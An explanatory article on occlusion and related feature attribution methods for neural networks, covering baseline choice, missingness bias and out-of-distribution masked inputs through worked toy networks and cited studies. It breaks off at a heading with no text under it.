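# Occlusion and weight perturbation as ways to attribute a neural network's output to its input features

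## How occlusion scores a feature

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a review, a score for its part in that output. The models are usually neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A trained network may have millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why it gave a photograph a particular label. Occlusion, the most direct way to score a feature, masks the feature, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. Newer methods leave the input alone and change the weights attached to the feature.

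Such scores can show that a classifier relies on irrelevant words even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. The attributions for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

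A feature's contribution to an output differs from the output's sensitivity to that feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar earns far more in the second investment, so a sensitivity measure ranks it first. But if the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars come from the first. Attribution, in the sense that matters for occlusion, is how much of a particular output came from a feature, compared with a case in which the feature was absent.

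Occlusion makes that comparison literally. Write f(x) for the output of interest on the input x, typically the score or probability of one class, and b for the baseline, the value that takes the place of a masked feature. The occlusion score of feature i is then

R_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i set to b).

A positive score means that masking the feature lowered the output, so the feature had been raising it. A negative score means that the feature had been lowering the output. For a linear model with b = 0, the score is the feature's weight times its value, and Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion then agrees with all the gradient-based methods in their comparison. Nonlinearity causes the methods to give different scores.

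### A network small enough to work by hand

An example network has three input features and two hidden units. Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with no bias (added constant), and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is unit 1's output minus unit 2's. After training, the weights from each feature to units 1 and 2, in that order, are (0.8, −0.2) for feature 1, (0.4, 0.6) for feature 2 and (−1.0, 0.5) for feature 3.

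The input to explain is x = (1, 0.5, 0). Unit 1 forms 0.8·1 + 0.4·0.5 − 1.0·0 = 1.0. Unit 2 forms −0.2·1 + 0.6·0.5 + 0.5·0 = 0.1. Both sums are positive, so the output is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. Occlusion with baseline 0 repeats the calculation once for each feature:

| Masked feature | Input | Sum in unit 1 | Sum in unit 2 | Output after ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | |
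| 1 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.9 − (−0.1) = 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 3 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

Feature 2 has a positive occlusion score, even though on the full input it adds 0.2 to unit 1 and 0.3 to unit 2, and the output subtracts unit 2. Masking feature 2 lowers unit 1 by the full 0.2, but it lowers unit 2 only from 0.1 to 0, because the ReLU cuts off negative values. Feature 3 has the largest single weight in the network but scores 0, because its value already equals the baseline.

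The scores add up to 1.1, but masking all three features together lowers the output by only 0.9, from 0.9 to 0. Unlike many attribution methods, occlusion therefore does not guarantee completeness, the property that the scores sum to the difference between the output on x and the output on the baseline input.

### The sliding grey patch

The method became known through image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their classifier located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. The classifier was an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They moved a grey square across a test image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a map in which low values mark the regions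 that the output depends on.

In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball in view the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest response in the network's fifth layer was to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The strongest internal response therefore need not be the one the output depends on, and only measuring the output could show this. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model localises objects. Their three test images are enough to explain the technique but too few to show how often the conclusion holds. Zhou and colleagues (2014) filled the patch with random pixel values instead of grey, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*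 (2016).

Each position of the patch requires one forward pass, a complete run of the network from input to output. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, moved a patch of 29×29 pixels across images of 224×224 pixels, three pixels at a time. Explaining one image this way takes 4,356 passes and gives a map of 66×66 positions, which they then had to enlarge to the size of the image. Centring the patch on every pixel would take 50,176 passes, which they call prohibitively slow. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, moved patches of 32×32 pixels 16 pixels at a time, but still obtained only 2.4 occlusion maps per second on the image classifier VGG-16, against 204.1 for a method that works backwards through the network once. Occlusion is slow, but it needs only the network's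 outputs, so it works on networks that have no usable gradient, and even on a commercial model that outsiders can only query over the internet.

Patch size affects the scores as well as the speed. Ancona and colleagues occluded the same image with grey squares of several sizes, and the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. This is because the effect of masking a group of features generally differs from the sum of their separate effects. If a classifier can recognise a dog from either eye, a small patch that hides one eye scores close to zero, but a patch that hides both may lower the output. The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum, as in the example network, where a patch over features 1 and 2 scores 0.9 although their separate scores of 1.0 and 0.1 add up to 1.1. When Ancona and colleagues compared the summed scores of randomly chosen pixels or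 words with the output change from masking them together, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as the groups grew. There is therefore no correct patch size, because each size measures the effect of removing different groups of features.

### Masking many features at once

If single masks miss the joint effects, the obvious remedy is to try many combinations of masks, and four well-known procedures do so.

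LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. For an image, it divides the picture into superpixels, which are contiguous regions of similar pixels, and greys out random sets of them. For a text, it deletes random sets of words. It runs the network on each altered input and gives more weight to those closer to the original. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are present, with a limit on how many parts may have a nonzero coefficient, and uses the coefficients as the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image classifier from Google. They also note that if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain the label, whichever samples LIME uses.

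The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In attribution, the players are the features, which enter one at a time while those still absent are held at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when it enters, taken over all possible orders. Occlusion keeps only the case in which feature i enters last, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In the example network, feature 2 changes the output by −0.1 if it enters before feature 1 and by +0.1 if it enters after, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 1 gets the average of 0.8 and 1.0, which is 0.9, and the sum now matches the output. An exact calculation with d features requires the output for all 2^d subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) therefore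 includes a version for arbitrary models that estimates the values from a sample of subsets by a weighted linear fit, much as LIME does but with different weights.

RISE scores features without a fitted model. It runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the input and gives each feature the average output over the masks that left it visible. This method involves no subtraction, so a feature with no effect receives the average output over all masks rather than 0, and only the differences between scores are informative. If each feature in the example network is visible half the time, the expected scores are 0.85, 0.4 and 0.4.

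Some methods search for a mask by optimisation instead of sampling masks at random. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used gradient descent to find a small, smooth mask that has a large effect on the output when the pixels under it are blurred. Their objective penalised the mask's area and roughness. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that effect, area and roughness have no common unit, so different penalty settings yield different masks with no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area, for instance at 5% or 20% of the image, and search among smooth masks for the region of that size that keeps the output highest when everything else is blurred. Repeating the search over a range of areas shows how little of the image is enough to reach a given output. One can also search for the region whose removal lowers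 the output most. The masks must be smooth because an unrestricted search tends to find peculiar patterns that disrupt the network without removing anything a person would recognise as evidence.

Researchers commonly compare occlusion with two methods that do not mask features. Integrated gradients averages the gradient, the output's rate of change with respect to each feature, along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's difference from its baseline value. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it according to their contributions, until the score is distributed over the input features.

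On the example network, integrated gradients with baseline 0 and the basic form of LRP both give 1.0, −0.1 and 0. Feature 2 therefore scores +0.1 under occlusion, 0 under the Shapley value and −0.1 under these two methods, although all the figures are computed correctly. Occlusion and integrated gradients differ because occlusion removes feature 2 while feature 1 stays in place, which reaches the cut-off at unit 2, whereas integrated gradients shrinks all the features together and never reaches it. Such disagreement also occurs outside toy networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

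### What the score takes for granted

Interpreting the difference between two outputs as a feature's contribution requires two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the baseline is neutral, meaning that it removes the feature's contribution and adds none of its own. An ordinary network has no input value reserved for "absent", and Ancona and colleagues point out that the baseline must therefore come from the same range as real data. For example, a pixel masked with black is the same input as a pixel that really is black. They defend zero on the grounds that a network without biases, such as the one above, outputs exactly 0 when all its inputs are 0, and that networks with biases often come close. They call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary", and changing the baseline can change the score.

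The second assumption is that the output on a masked input is meaningful. The example network is a formula that accepts any three numbers. But an image classifier learned its weights from photographs, and its training did not determine what it should output for a photograph with a grey square in the middle. If the probability of "Pomeranian" falls when the square covers the dog's face, the cause may be the loss of the face, or it may be that the masked image is unlike the training photographs.

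## How the replacement value biases the score

Because an ordinary network has no input value for "absent", an occlusion score compares the feature's value with one particular other value, which has effects of its own. The example network shows how much this can matter. With baseline 0 its features scored 1.0, 0.1 and 0. Baseline 1 gives different results:

| Masked feature | Input | Sum in unit 1 | Sum in unit 2 | Output after ReLU | Score |
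|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 3 | (1, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0.9 − (−0.6) = 1.5 |

The ranking has reversed, although the network and the input are unchanged. Baseline 0.5 gives a third set of scores: 0.5, 0 and 0.75. Each feature scores 0 under one of these three baselines.

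In this network one can separate what the mask removes from what the baseline adds. A feature with value 0 contributes nothing to either hidden unit, because any weight times 0 is 0. So 0 can stand for absence, and the score with any other baseline b splits in two:

R_i = [f(x) − f(x with x_i set to 0)] + [f(x with x_i set to 0) − f(x with x_i set to b)].

The left bracket measures the effect of removing the feature. The right bracket is the added bias, the part of the score that comes from the baseline. With baseline 1, feature 3 scores 0 + 1.5. There was nothing to remove, so the whole score comes from the 1 that the mask inserted. Feature 1 scores 1.0 − 1.0, so the added bias cancels its contribution. Feature 2 scores 0.1 + 0, and its added bias is zero only because the network outputs 0.8 whether feature 2 is 0 or 1.

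The distinction is less clear in an image classifier. A pixel value of 0 still adds nothing to the sums in the first layer, but a block of zeros next to ordinary pixels forms a pattern that later layers respond to. A value of 0 also doesn't always mean black. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) subtracted an average colour from its ImageNet photographs and rescaled the result, so black entered the network as about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 in the red, green and blue channels, and 0 stood for a brownish grey.

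### Features that already equal the baseline

Feature 3 scored 0 under baseline 0 because its value was already 0. When x_i equals the baseline b, masking leaves the input unchanged, so the score is f(x) − f(x) = 0 for any network.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical example. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of 0, blood sugar receives no share of the high-risk prediction. The same baseline is also misleading for a healthy patient, because replacing a normal reading with 0 gives the model a case of extreme hypoglycaemia, and the change in output reflects a value the patient never had.

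Their article is about integrated gradients, which also gives a score of 0 to any feature that equals its baseline b, because its formula contains the factor x_i − b. When they explained an image classifier's output with a black baseline, the attribution for "killer whale" did not highlight the black parts of the whale. Hsieh and colleagues prove that the same happens with any method whose score has the form (x_i − b)·K, whatever K is. This covers integrated gradients and LRP, whose implicit baseline is 0. They also prove it for Shapley values with a fixed baseline, since adding a feature that already equals its baseline changes nothing, whatever order the features are added in.

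The further a value is from the baseline, the more its replacement changes the input, and the more likely it is to change the output. A value equal to the baseline always gets a score of 0. A black mask therefore biases the scores towards bright pixels, and Hsieh and colleagues report that explanations tuned to such masks often leave out important dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog. The problem is more serious for images of handwritten digits, which are white strokes on black. The empty area to the left of a 7's stem helps distinguish it from a 9, but occlusion with a black baseline can only give those pixels a score of 0.

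Hsieh and colleagues respond by using no baseline. They look for the smallest change to a given set of features alone that makes the network predict another class. The smaller the change, the more relevant the set. Finding the true minimum is intractable for modern networks, so they estimate it with an adversarial attack, a gradient-based search for small changes that alter the prediction. A second search then builds up the set of relevant features step by step. On digits, the method picked out both the strokes and the empty areas that mattered. On their summary measure for digits, where lower is better, it scored 82.8, the plain gradient 91.7, occlusion 104.4 and a random ranking 193.8. They acknowledge that their method was bound to do well on a measure it optimises. The plain gradient's good result is more informative, and they suspect it arises because the gradient uses no baseline. *Good-looking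 but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) raises the separate objection that nothing guarantees the altered inputs resemble the training data.

### Colour, edges and the blank image

A baseline can bias the score through its colour, the outline of the mask and the class that the network assigns to a blank input. These three sources of bias have different remedies.

Colour is the best studied. Any constant colour has the blind spot described above, and Sturmfels and colleagues therefore compared several alternatives for images. Each removes one fault and leaves or introduces another:

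| Baseline | Reason for using it | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| For each pixel, the valid value farthest from its own | Never equals the pixel | Contains a lot of information about the original image |
| Blurred copy of the image | Looks to people like missing information | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform random noise | Prefers no colour | Comes close to some pixels by chance |
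| Random noise centred on the image | The amount of noise is adjustable | Treats neighbouring pixels as independent |
| Other images from the training data | Uses values from real data | Gives lower scores to typical values |

Hsieh and colleagues observed the fault in the last row, and also point out that blurring hardly changes an object that is already blurred. Averaging the scores over many random baselines removes the chance matches, but one must still choose the distribution to draw them from. Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 images by masking the top-ranked pixels, but did not conclude which baseline is best. That test needs a baseline too, and the blurred baseline did especially well when they masked by blurring.

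The outline of the mask is a separate problem that changing its colour would not fix, because a network may treat the edges and corners of a black square as part of the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) masked small squares in a photograph of a flatworm. The image classifier ResNet-50 then labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares they had masked. They note that "crossword puzzle" is not an entirely unreasonable label for an image scattered with black squares.

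A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 even when the whole image is black, and nothing in its training makes it spread them evenly across the classes. As masks cover more of the image, the predictions can drift towards the class the network predicts for a blank image. In the example network, the output on a fully masked input is 0 with baseline 0 but −0.7 with baseline 1. This drift affects LIME, RISE and sampled Shapley values more than single-patch occlusion, because those methods routinely hide a large part of the input at once. The drift can also change the ranking of the patches. An equal drift for every patch would raise all the scores together and leave their ranking unchanged, but there is no reason to expect one, because a black square changes a bright region far more than a dark one.

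### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues introduced the name missingness bias for the systematic shift in a model's predictions that masking causes. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean data. Let p_c be the share of clean inputs to which the model assigns class c, and q_c the share after masking each feature at random with some fixed probability. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, summed over all classes:

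missingness bias = Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c).

The KL divergence of the masked predictions' class frequencies from the clean ones is 0 if masking leaves the frequencies unchanged, and grows as they move apart. If a model labels half of all clean scans "tumor" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the divergence is 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Jain and colleagues tracked the entropy of the predictions, which is highest when they spread evenly over all classes. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over K classes, the KL divergence equals log K minus the entropy of the masked predictions.

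Because the measure uses only totals, it can miss errors that cancel. If masking changed equal numbers of predictions from "tumor" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumor", the result would be 0. The measure can also be positive when the model has no fault, because a mask that covers a tumor removes the evidence for it and makes "healthy" a sensible prediction. Showing a fault therefore also requires cases where the mask leaves the evidence visible.

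Jain and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of losing evidence from the bias added by the replacement value. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so the researchers had to black out 16×16-pixel squares. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares of that size and processes them as a set, so the researchers could delete squares without replacing them.

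Removing half the squares at random made ResNet-50's predictions pile up in a few unrelated classes, among them "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. Removing the least relevant squares first also changed ResNet-50's labels quickly, which is hard to explain by lost evidence. By the time a quarter of the image was masked, most of the new labels had nothing to do with the original ones.

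Using the mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel as the baseline gave much the same results as black. Blurring reduced the bias without removing it, but it also hid less, since a person could still roughly identify the object in a fully blurred picture. Masking superpixels instead of squares did not solve the problem either. Very large squares did reduce the bias, which would be expected if edges were part of the cause, because large squares have less outline for the same area.

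The comparison between the two networks changes both the architecture and the way squares are removed, so Jain and colleagues also ran the transformer with blacked-out squares. It showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than with deleted squares, so much of the transformer's advantage came from its architecture. When they retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out, it kept its original labels far more often under masking.

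To test how this bias affects LIME, they explained the same predictions with eight baseline colours, obtained by switching red, green and blue fully on or off, and compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly better than random ones, which shows that the choice of baseline can affect which squares rank highest more than the content of the image does. The test does not show how much explanations would differ between more common baselines, such as grey and the mean colour, because six of the eight colours are more garish than any in common use.

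Attributions can also be skewed for reasons unrelated to baselines. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained text classifiers on random labels and found that even the plain gradient, which has no baseline, could strongly favour the start of the text.

### A tumour that stays in view

Sridhar and colleagues describe a vision transformer, trained on brain scans, that correctly labels an unmasked scan "tumor" and gives the same label when it receives only part of the relevant area. But when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across their masked scans, the predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when they did not mask the central squares, where a tumour was most likely to be.

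This shift biases occlusion scores. If blacking out normal tissue lowers the probability of "tumor", the formula gives that tissue a positive score, as if it had helped to reveal the tumour. LIME's results on the same kind of scan are consistent with this bias. When Sridhar and colleagues corrected the model's outputs for the shift with a linear adjustment they call MCal, LIME tended to give less weight to squares at the border, where relevant features are less likely to occur.

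The reason the shift went towards "healthy" is less certain. Scans already contain black areas, so the model may treat a black square as ordinary background, and more background as a sign of less tumour. Sridhar and colleagues do not test this explanation. Their case shows that using a transformer does not by itself prevent the bias when the mask is made of black pixels, even though Jain and colleagues had found black squares fairly harmless to a transformer on ImageNet. Medical scans vary less than ImageNet photographs, and according to Sridhar and colleagues, nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data and the model's architecture.

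### Compared with what?

A defender of occlusion can argue that the score should depend on the baseline, because saying how much a feature contributed requires saying what would have been there instead. Sarpong and Commey describe the reference as the answer to the question "Compared to what?" They hold that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should therefore report theirs. On this view, the two rankings from the example network are both correct, since one describes the effect of changing each feature to 0 and the other the effect of changing it to 1. The blind spot is then intended too, because a feature at its baseline value counts as missing and should receive no credit. According to Sturmfels and colleagues, the creators of integrated gradients acknowledged this.

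Different contrasts call for different answers, so two attribution maps for the same prediction can differ without either being wrong. Hsieh and colleagues asked why a network had classified a digit as a 7 and not a 9, and their method highlighted the upper left, where extra white pixels would complete a 9. When they asked why it was not a 2, the method highlighted the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would make a 2.

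The defence works when the baseline describes a situation that someone wants to compare with, and the person reporting the score states that baseline. In the investor example, setting an investment to 0 means not making it, which is the alternative an investor would consider. For a patient's blood sugar, a normal level is a useful baseline, but 0 is not. The defence doesn't apply to a default baseline that nobody chose with a question in mind.

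When part of a brain scan is covered with a black square, the score is the difference between the model's output on the original scan and its output on the covered one. Doctors don't need that comparison. They would read the map of scores as showing where the evidence for a tumour lies, and the scores support that reading only if the black squares themselves had no effect on the output. A doctor who is told that the baseline was black knows which comparison the software made, but not how much of each score came from the square.

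## What happens when masked inputs fall outside the training distribution

Masking features with a baseline that adds no information of its own can still produce an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. Training determines a network's output on a new input only as far as it resembles the training examples, and ordinary training does not penalise absurd outputs on OOD inputs.

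This fault is distinct from added bias, although one mask can have both. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) objects that masking tests on medical images may produce OOD images, and that it is unclear which replacement values are neutral. Replacing a patient's normal blood sugar with a high reading that fits the rest of the record produces a realistic patient, but it adds bias because the new value is evidence of diabetes. Replacing a two-year-old's weight with the average for all patients, say 70 kilograms, favours neither heavy nor light patients, but no two-year-old weighs that much. Averaging the score over many baselines would not help, because most other patients' weights are also impossible for a two-year-old.

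### Two models that agree on every data point

Take a dataset in which two features always have the same value, so that half the examples are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The models

f = x₁ and g = 6·x₁ − 5·x₂

both output 0 on the first kind of example and 1 on the second. No test on such data could tell them apart, but occlusion with baseline 0 gives them very different scores at (1, 1):

| Masked feature | Input | Output of f | Score under f | Output of g | Score under g |
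|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | 1 | | 1 | |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 6 | −5 |

The disagreement comes entirely from the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data. Added bias does not contribute to it, because a feature with value 0 adds nothing to a weighted sum.

Training can produce either f or g, depending on the initial weights. Suppose a linear model w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ learns by gradient descent to output the shared value. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the error times the feature's value. Because the two values are always equal, both weights change by the same amount, and the gap w₁ − w₂ keeps its random initial value. The data determine only the sum of the weights, which must reach 1, so an initial gap of 1 leads to f and a gap of 11 leads to g.

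Initial weights are normally small, so a gap of 11 is unrealistic, but much smaller gaps can change the ranking. A gap of 0.2 gives occlusion scores of 0.6 and 0.4 at (1, 1), and a gap of −0.2 reverses them. Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all the weights, would close the gap and bring both scores to about 0.5. The scores therefore depend on the random initial weights and a training setting, neither of which affects the outputs on the data.

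Similar cases can arise with real data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that whenever n features vary in only d independent ways, the data satisfy n − d constraints. Each constraint gives an expression that equals zero on every data point, so adding it to a model changes no output on the data. Here the constraint is x₁ − x₂ = 0, and g is f + 5·(x₁ − x₂). Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, so image classifiers can agree on photographs yet differ in many ways on other inputs.

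### What people expect a score to reflect

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to occlusion-like scores because of this dependence on incidental details of training. They think the more familiar objection, that nobody can tell whether lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the output to change on an OOD input, is too weak. That objection has led some researchers to retrain networks on masked data. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there is no ambiguity, because replacing the features changed the output, and that a model for which the masked input was familiar would be a different model.

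Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a feature's score to reflect how the model has learned to treat that feature as evidence. People don't expect it to reflect the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, or the model prior, the tendencies a model's design gives it before training. On an OOD input, the seed and the prior still influence the output, but the model has learned nothing from the data that would outweigh them. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

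For example, someone might train BERT, a pretrained language model, further to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, they replace the word with BERT's special mask token and subtract the model's output on that token from its output on the word. Every masked input is then the same lone token, which never appeared in the sentiment data, so sentiment training did not push the model toward any particular output for it. If one training run happens to produce a model that outputs 0.2 for the token and another produces one that outputs 0.7, a word that both models rate 0.9 scores 0.7 with the first model and 0.2 with the second.

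The argument is convincing in this extreme case, but it does not show how large the effect is in ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that networks are sensitive to the random seed even on familiar inputs, so masked inputs differ only in degree. They measure how badly models handle masked text and how much of the problem disappears when training includes it. They infer the seed's influence on explanations and do not measure how far scores diverge between models trained with different seeds.

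### Masked text before and after training on it

Hase and colleagues trained two related language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They trained ten copies of each model on each task, using different random seeds. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random in five ways, and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the share of tokens removed was the same for every method, they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each method made the input.

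The models lost the least accuracy when the researchers replaced tokens with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. On the film reviews, setting a token's internal representation to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. On the same task, deleting tokens, which shortens the text, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

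Averaging over plausible replacement words did worst, often by more than 10 points, although it is meant to keep the text realistic. The comparison was uneven because Hase and colleagues used only one random mask per text for this much slower method, but took a majority vote over ten for each of the other four. A plausible replacement can also change a sentence's meaning, which could lower accuracy even if the text is familiar to the model.

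A second comparison gives stronger evidence because it changes the training instead of the mask. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every example to the training batches, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and the original label. This lowered accuracy on unmasked test data by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On masked SNLI texts, BERT's accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. The removed words were still missing, so a large part of the original drop in accuracy had another cause.

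The same training also changed how easily a few words could appear to explain a prediction. For each of 500 test examples per dataset, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words and kept the one that best preserved the model's confidence when they masked the rest. On SNLI, ordinary models were on average 1.54 points more confident on the selected words than on the full text, whereas models trained on masked text were 15.38 points less confident. A search on an ordinary model can evidently find fragments that produce high confidence without containing the evidence for it. This measure changed little on the other datasets. The opposite test looks for words whose removal lowers confidence most, and it gave smaller drops on every dataset after the new training, by up to 24.16 points.

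Training on masked inputs is in some tension with the argument for it. Hase and colleagues insisted that a model familiar with masked inputs is a different model, so this training cannot explain a model already in use. It helps only people willing to deploy the retrained model. Hase and colleagues also say that it does not guarantee that the seed and the prior stop mattering.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that removing even randomly selected pixels changes image models' predictions, and that vision transformers resist this better than convolutional networks, as Jain and colleagues also found. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that black inputs with no content can be made to produce high confidence. Like the accuracy figures for text, these results measure how a model reacts to unfamiliar inputs. They don't measure how far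 those inputs lie from the training data, which is a separate question because a network may give sensible outputs on an input that is nothing like its training examples.

### Two ways to remove a feature

One way to avoid impossible inputs is conditional removal, which replaces a feature with values that are plausible given the remaining features and averages the outputs. Interventional (or marginal) removal draws the replacement from the whole dataset, regardless of the other features' values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same result only when the features are independent of one another.

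In the example, interventional removal of feature 1 at (1, 1) replaces it with 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it still evaluates the models at (0, 1). Conditional removal always replaces it with 1, because that is the only plausible value of x₁ when x₂ = 1. Removing either feature conditionally therefore leaves the input unchanged, so both features score 0.

The conditional Shapley value of each feature is 0.25, not 0. With no feature known, the average output is 0.5. The first feature added determines the other's value, so it raises the output to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each gets half of the 0.5 increase.

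| Removal | Method | Scores under f | Scores under g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Occlusion | (0.5, 0) | (3, −2.5) |
| Interventional | Shapley value | (0.5, 0) | (3, −2.5) |
| Conditional | Occlusion | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Conditional | Shapley value | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Conditional removal gives f and g the same scores, and interventional removal does not. Researchers disagree about which of these is the mistake.

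### The case for conditional removal

Frye and colleagues argue that two models which behave identically on the data deserve the same explanation. The outputs −5 and 6 never occur in practice, so scores built from them describe behaviour that nobody will see. In their view, evaluating a neural network on inputs unlike the data gives meaningless outputs. It also isn't a controlled study of the function, because a complex network may behave erratically away from the data. Developers can also build a model that behaves differently on masked inputs than on real ones, so that its explanations hide a feature it relies on.

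Frye and colleagues tested interventional and conditional removal on artificial data where they knew what made a point unusual. Each of 10,000 points had 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, separated the two groups perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if the five largest Shapley values did not belong to the first five features. With interventional removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Far fewer were wrong with conditional removal.

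Interventional removal combines some features of the point with features from another point. If the hidden value was 0 for one point and 1 for the other, the combination mixes low and high readings and looks like an outlier, so the procedure creates the abnormality it is supposed to locate. A defender of interventional removal could reply that the forest does respond to those mixtures, and that Frye and colleagues took their correct answer from how they generated the data rather than from what the forest computes.

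Another of their experiments can support either side. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. Shapley values based on the separate forests' accuracy agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. Frye and colleagues count this in favour of conditional removal, since it identifies the features that best predict the label. But if separately trained models give the same answer, the scores reflect the data at least as much as the model being examined.

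### The case for interventional removal

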